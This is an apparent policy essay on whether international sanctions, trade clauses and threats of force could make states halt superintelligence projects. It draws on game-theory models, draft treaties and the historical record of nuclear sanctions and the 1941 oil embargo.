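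Size is also a poor measure of leverage over AI. India, Brazil, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain would meet both conditions without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which control most of the chokepoints. The agreement would be stronger if it also required some of those four to join before it took effect.

Critics object that Washington could press members one at a time and offer each a good deal for leaving. Proponents suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, but they admit that the agreement needs governments deeply convinced of the danger. Conviction would probably matter more than the penalties, because a government that feared losing American military protection would not stay in the agreement to avoid a tariff.

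Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with both superpowers. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that still refused. They think the other countries have to join because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both superpowers might gain a couple of years before someone else did. Few states could withstand sanctions from a coalition that controlled both the dollar and most rare earth refining. But the plan assumes that the United States and China, the two governments hardest to persuade, have already agreed to stop.

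Another draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article XII would let any member act against a state or company that was developing superintelligence or about to start, whether or not that state had signed. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The drafters call the text illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law.

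Hendrycks and colleagues give sanctions a much smaller role, because they rely on the great powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China in return for a share of the benefits. Under that plan, nobody would be left to sanction the leading project.

| Proposal | Who imposes sanctions | On whom | If sanctions fail |
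|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-powers agreement | Middle powers, later perhaps a superpower | Any state outside the checks, including the United States and China | Self-defence in extreme cases |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | The remaining states | Disruption of the project |
| Article XII | Any member | Any state or company, member or not | Sabotage, seizure or attack |
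| Hendrycks and colleagues | States that control AI chips | Terrorists and small pariah states | Sabotage, which is also the main threat between great powers |

### The government's choice

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will continue its AI project while

*p × V > S + R*

where *p* is the chance it sees of winning, *V* is how much better off it would be if it won than if it stopped, *S* is what the sanctions would cost it, and *R* is the extra risk it sees in continuing, such as losing control of the AI. Denial lowers *p*, since a project without chips is less likely to succeed. Coercion raises *S*.

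All four values are the government's own estimates, and they depend on what it expects others to do. If it thinks a rival will build the same AI anyway, stopping does little to avert a disaster, so *R* is small. Stopping would also mean losing to that rival, so *V* is large. Sanctions therefore work better if the rival has visibly stopped too.

Sanctions that would stop a project early on can fail to stop it near the end. Suppose a government values winning at 200% of its annual national output and puts the extra risk at 5%. Sanctions cost it 3% of annual output each year until the project ends.

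| Expected years to success | Chance of winning | *p × V* | *S + R* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 24% + 5% = 29% | Stop |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 15% + 5% = 20% | Continue |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 6% + 5% = 11% | Continue |

Without sanctions, the government would continue even in the first row, since 20% is more than 5%, but the sanctions make it stop. When success is two years away, its chance of winning is five times as high, and it expects only two years of sanctions instead of eight. Sanctions would then have to cost it almost half of its output every year to make it stop.

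Fear of the technology could still make the state stop at that point. If the government considers losing control of the AI as bad as losing ten years of output, it will stop once it thinks continuing adds more than a 9.4% chance of losing control. Convincing officials of the danger may therefore achieve more than any further sanctions.

The early success also depends on what the government expects. If it expects the coalition to collapse after four years instead of eight, *S* falls to 12% and the government continues. It also continues if it expects the sanctions to stay in place even after it stops, because stopping would then not reduce its losses.

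The value of winning could be much higher than in the example. Forethought imagines an American superintelligence that raises the United States' share of world output from about a quarter today to 99%. A government that believed this would accept enormous losses for even a small chance of winning. Proponents of the middle-powers proposal concede that a superpower might hold out against complete economic isolation if it thought victory was close. They argue that harsh sanctions would at least slow the project while members prepared military threats.

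Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If governments share those expectations, a coalition formed in 2027 might be too late to rely on economic pressure alone.

A coalition also needs a way to confirm that the government has stopped. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. A state that has a dangerous model therefore cannot prove that it has given the model up, so the coalition will hesitate to lift the sanctions and the state has less reason to comply. This is another reason to demand a halt before the training run.

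### When two rivals would both stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, uses game theory to argue that only some conditions make each superpower better off racing whatever the other does. Many people assume that this is always the case, and that neither superpower would therefore stop.

In their model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a loss of *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but, if it wins, carries a 15% risk of losing control. The authors base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

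*C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e*<sup>−*r*/σ</sup>*) × L − 1*

and if its rival races, it does better by pausing when

*C ≥ [(1 − r) × W / r] × (e*<sup>*r*/σ</sup> *− 1) × L − 1*

Here *r* is the 15% risk, *L* is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is close to zero, the stronger state is almost certain to win.

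For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1, *L* = 0.5) with σ at 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. If both states put the cost of losing control below 1.6, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The model does not include sanctions, but adding them takes only one more term. Suppose outsiders impose a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the value of winning, on any state that races.

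| Two equal states | Smallest *C* for pausing if the rival pauses | Smallest *C* for pausing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, with sanctions | 0.8 | 5.2 |

With the penalty, each state needs only half as much fear before it will join a mutual pause. Sharing the benefits of AI has much the same effect, because it reduces what the winner gains over the loser. But the states still have to trust each other. With *C* at 3, for example, each would race if it expected the other to, even under sanctions, so sanctions alone can't replace inspections.

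The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because a pause lets the leader keep its advantage and takes away the follower's best chance to overtake. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, it would join a mutual pause at almost any positive *C*, while its rival would join only if *C* were 3.1 or more.

When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely in the end, so a pause there is more like slow and careful development. An indefinite halt would take away the leader's prize too, so the leader might resist it much more than the model implies.

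The paper cites expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of government AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that has a high *W* and probably a low *C*, the combination most likely to produce a race.

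### How often sanctions have worked

The best-known count of past sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The book gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the product is 9 or more. In the 2007 edition, 34% of roughly 200 cases since the First World War succeeded. The rate was about half for modest demands and about 30% for major changes of policy, which would include giving up an AI project.

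The political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that the target had not made the concession in eight. He rejected the rest because they were not really economic sanctions or because the evidence was unclear.

Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions work alone, whereas governments usually combine them with other kinds of pressure. Pape's count of about 4% is the better guide for a coalition that has ruled out force and has few other means of pressure. Hufbauer's rate is more relevant to a plan like Article XII, which is backed by a military threat, but any success would then be only partly due to the sanctions.

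Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed, so they largely leave out targets that gave in to a threat. The targets that remain were mostly unusually stubborn or expected to cope with the sanctions. Daniel Drezner studied American economic threats over trade, labour and environmental rules, and found that targets were more likely to make concessions at the threat stage than after sanctions began. Those demands were much smaller than a demand to give up superintelligence, but the same pattern should hold, because a government that has already suffered damage from sanctions has less to gain by giving in.

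A threat works best if the target can see that the coalition is ready to carry it out. In the Hoover Institution report *On Day One*, Bromley and Freymann (2024) argue that China may be more likely to attack Taiwan if Washington has no visible economic plan for responding. A coalition that wanted to deter an AI project could similarly publish lists of the goods and banks it would target, pass the necessary laws and fill its stockpiles in advance.

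### The record on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because governments pursued them for security and were often willing to sacrifice a lot for them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions against these programmes had a success that is easy to overlook, which was to deter states from starting them. From the late 1970s, American law made the threat of sanctions credible, and Miller finds that this deterred states that depended on the United States. The states that started programmes anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

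Suppose 100 governments consider a nuclear programme. Under the threat of sanctions, 80 drop the idea. The other 20 start, and sanctions later stop four of them. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20%. But the policy prevented or stopped 84 programmes if the threat deterred all 80 governments, and only 14 if 70 of them would have dropped the idea anyway. Historians can rarely tell how many governments the threat deterred, because other things also discouraged nuclear programmes in the same decades, including American alliances and the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

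| State | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In the mid-1970s the United States threatened reactor finance and the wider alliance | Cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Pakistan | The United States cut aid in 1979, restored it in the early 1980s and cut it again in 1990 | Tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | Loss of nuclear fuel, later broad sanctions over apartheid | Built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 |
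| Libya | American and UN sanctions, and fear of attack | Gave up its programme in 2003, before it had a bomb |
| Iran | Oil and banking sanctions, especially from 2012 | Accepted limits in 2015, and exceeded them after the United States left the agreement in 2018 |
| North Korea | Threats and offers of aid, then heavy UN sanctions from 2006 | Froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, then built and tested bombs |

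South Korea is the clearest success. The United States made its threat early, and South Korea relied on the United States for defence as well as trade. No middle power has that kind of leverage over the United States or China, but a coalition led by both superpowers would have it over many smaller states.

The United States restored aid to Pakistan because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's nuclear programme continued. A coalition sanctioning AI development would be similarly tempted to ease its sanctions whenever it wanted the developer state's help with a war or a financial crisis.

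South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear bombs is only limited evidence that sanctions make a state stop, because it had other causes. The end of the fighting in Angola removed much of the military reason for the bombs, and the government was about to hand power to the black majority. Sanctions probably contributed to the political change, but their target was apartheid. Libya's decision to end its nuclear weapons programme also had several causes. It had made little progress towards a bomb, its government wanted foreign investment, and the United States had just invaded Iraq.

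Iran's case supports the view that sanctions can bring a government to negotiate limits on a programme it refuses to abandon. It also shows the damage done when a sanctioning state breaks the deal. After the United States did so in 2018, Iranian officials had good reason to doubt that further concessions would bring lasting relief. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026), mistrust and perceptions of bad faith now dominate Iran's relationship with the NPT system.

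These cases suggest that the threat of sanctions is most useful against states that depend on the coalition and have not yet started a programme. There may be many such states. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 research projects on human-level general AI in 37 countries, though most probably had far too little compute. The United States and China have already started and depend much less on others, so the poor record of sanctions against ongoing programmes is more relevant to them.

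AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that probably make sanctions less effective. A bomb protects the state that has it without necessarily making it dominant, so *V* had a limit. A state could also stop just short of a bomb and keep the option of building one, as Iran did for years. But AI might escape its owner's control, which nobody expected of a nuclear weapon. A government that takes this danger seriously has its own reason to stop, which North Korea never had.

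### Trade as a reason to join

Treaties can also make trade a benefit of membership. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention did the same for some chemicals with both military and civilian uses, and its main ban started in 2000. Almost every country now belongs to both treaties.

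The trade clauses seem to have helped. South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, apparently in part because it feared losing export markets. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, warning that they could otherwise lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales a year. But China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. This money may have mattered as much to them as the threat to their trade.

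*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar clause for AI. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the state's regulation of the most powerful AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, and later add ownership records and random audits. Belfield notes that each dual-use nuclear good on the main international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Members would therefore find it easier to withhold chips than nuclear goods, as long as those few manufacturers were in member states.

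The NPT offers its members a similar exchange. Iran, for example, keeps a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons and accepting inspections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An AI agreement could promise chips for medicine, science and ordinary business on the same terms. States would then lose more by refusing, and those that cooperated would be no worse off.

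Such clauses become stronger as more countries join. Suppose a state values the freedom to build its own advanced AI at 1% of its output, and would lose 4% if it could trade with nobody. If members account for 20% of its trade, staying out costs it 0.8%, so it stays out. At 30%, staying out costs it 1.2%, so it joins. Each new member makes others more likely to join. Proponents of the middle-powers agreement hope that this process will eventually reach the superpowers, since one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining.

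In this example, a state that valued its AI project at 20% of its output would stay out even if every other country had joined. No state had that much at stake in the ozone treaty, because substitutes for the banned chemicals soon became available at a modest cost. Trade clauses seem well suited to drawing in countries like Malaysia or Brazil, which want chips more than they want superintelligence. The superpowers would have to join for some other reason, most likely fear of the technology or of each other.

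### Secrecy, haste and war

Sanctions that fail to stop a project could make it more dangerous, for example by giving the developer state a reason to hide its work. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and keep some in military data centres that inspectors can't enter.

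A state would struggle to hide its largest training runs. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need around 125 megawatts, as much as a small city. Barnett suggests looking for secret sites through satellite images, power lines and purchase records. But 10,000 chips need only about 12.5 megawatts, no more than a large factory. A finished model can run on a few chips, so the coalition can rely less on finding the project if it waits.

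A sanctioned government may also neglect safety to finish sooner. In the earlier example, a year of safety tests would cost it another 3% of a year's output in sanctions. If it considered losing control of the AI as bad as losing ten years of output, it would accept that cost only if it thought the tests reduced the chance of losing control by more than 0.3 percentage points. A government that underestimated the danger would skip them. The coalition could remove this incentive by suspending some penalties while inspectors confirmed that the state was only testing.

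Sanctions could even start a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing now, but think it might start if it believed the United States was. A chip ban from a country that continues its own AI development looks like an attempt to win. The United States would be more credible if it stopped first, or at the same time, and let Chinese inspectors verify that it had.

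The worst outcome of sanctions is war. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's money after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. President Roosevelt apparently meant to let some sales continue, but officials refused to release the money to pay for them, so the freeze became a complete oil embargo. Japan had enough oil for less than two years of war. Its leaders concluded that they had to either give up their conquests or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel, and in December they attacked.

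The sanctions led to war because Japan's position was getting worse every month and its leaders would not accept the American terms, which included leaving China. The episode also shows that when sanctions are enforced through banks, officials who block payments can escalate a conflict by several steps without any decision by their government.

A chip embargo would probably create less urgency than an oil embargo, because installed chips keep working after the supply stops, while fuel runs out. Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would also gain a state less than seizing oil fields, because the factories depend on foreign engineers and materials. But seizing them could still cut off its rivals' supply, and a state that had already lost access to Taiwan's chips would have less to lose from a war there. The danger of war would be greatest if the embargo applied to China while the United States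 kept buying Taiwanese chips for its own AI.

The sanctioning states might also start the war themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rival states have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in role-playing games about AI, states that were behind often started conflicts near the end of the race. These games are weak evidence, since players don't have to live with the consequences, but real states would have the same motive.

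Rendall and colleagues give some reasons why states might be more cautious about attacking: leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They think the risk of attack would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then sanctions would probably have failed, since the developer state would think it was close to winning.

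Article XII is meant to limit escalation. A member that used force would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the treaty as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate. But the members would be bombing data centres in a state outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise. The legal basis is also disputed, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a training run as one.

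Proponents of a halt accept many of these dangers but consider an uncontrolled race worse. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI projects would probably be willing to enforce a ban on others. That willingness makes the threat more credible, but it makes war more likely if the threat fails. The coalition can lower that risk by offering terms that the developer state's leaders could accept without humiliation, which Japan was not offered in 1941. Such terms could include a halt that applies equally to everyone, continued use of existing AI, and a fixed schedule for restoring trade.
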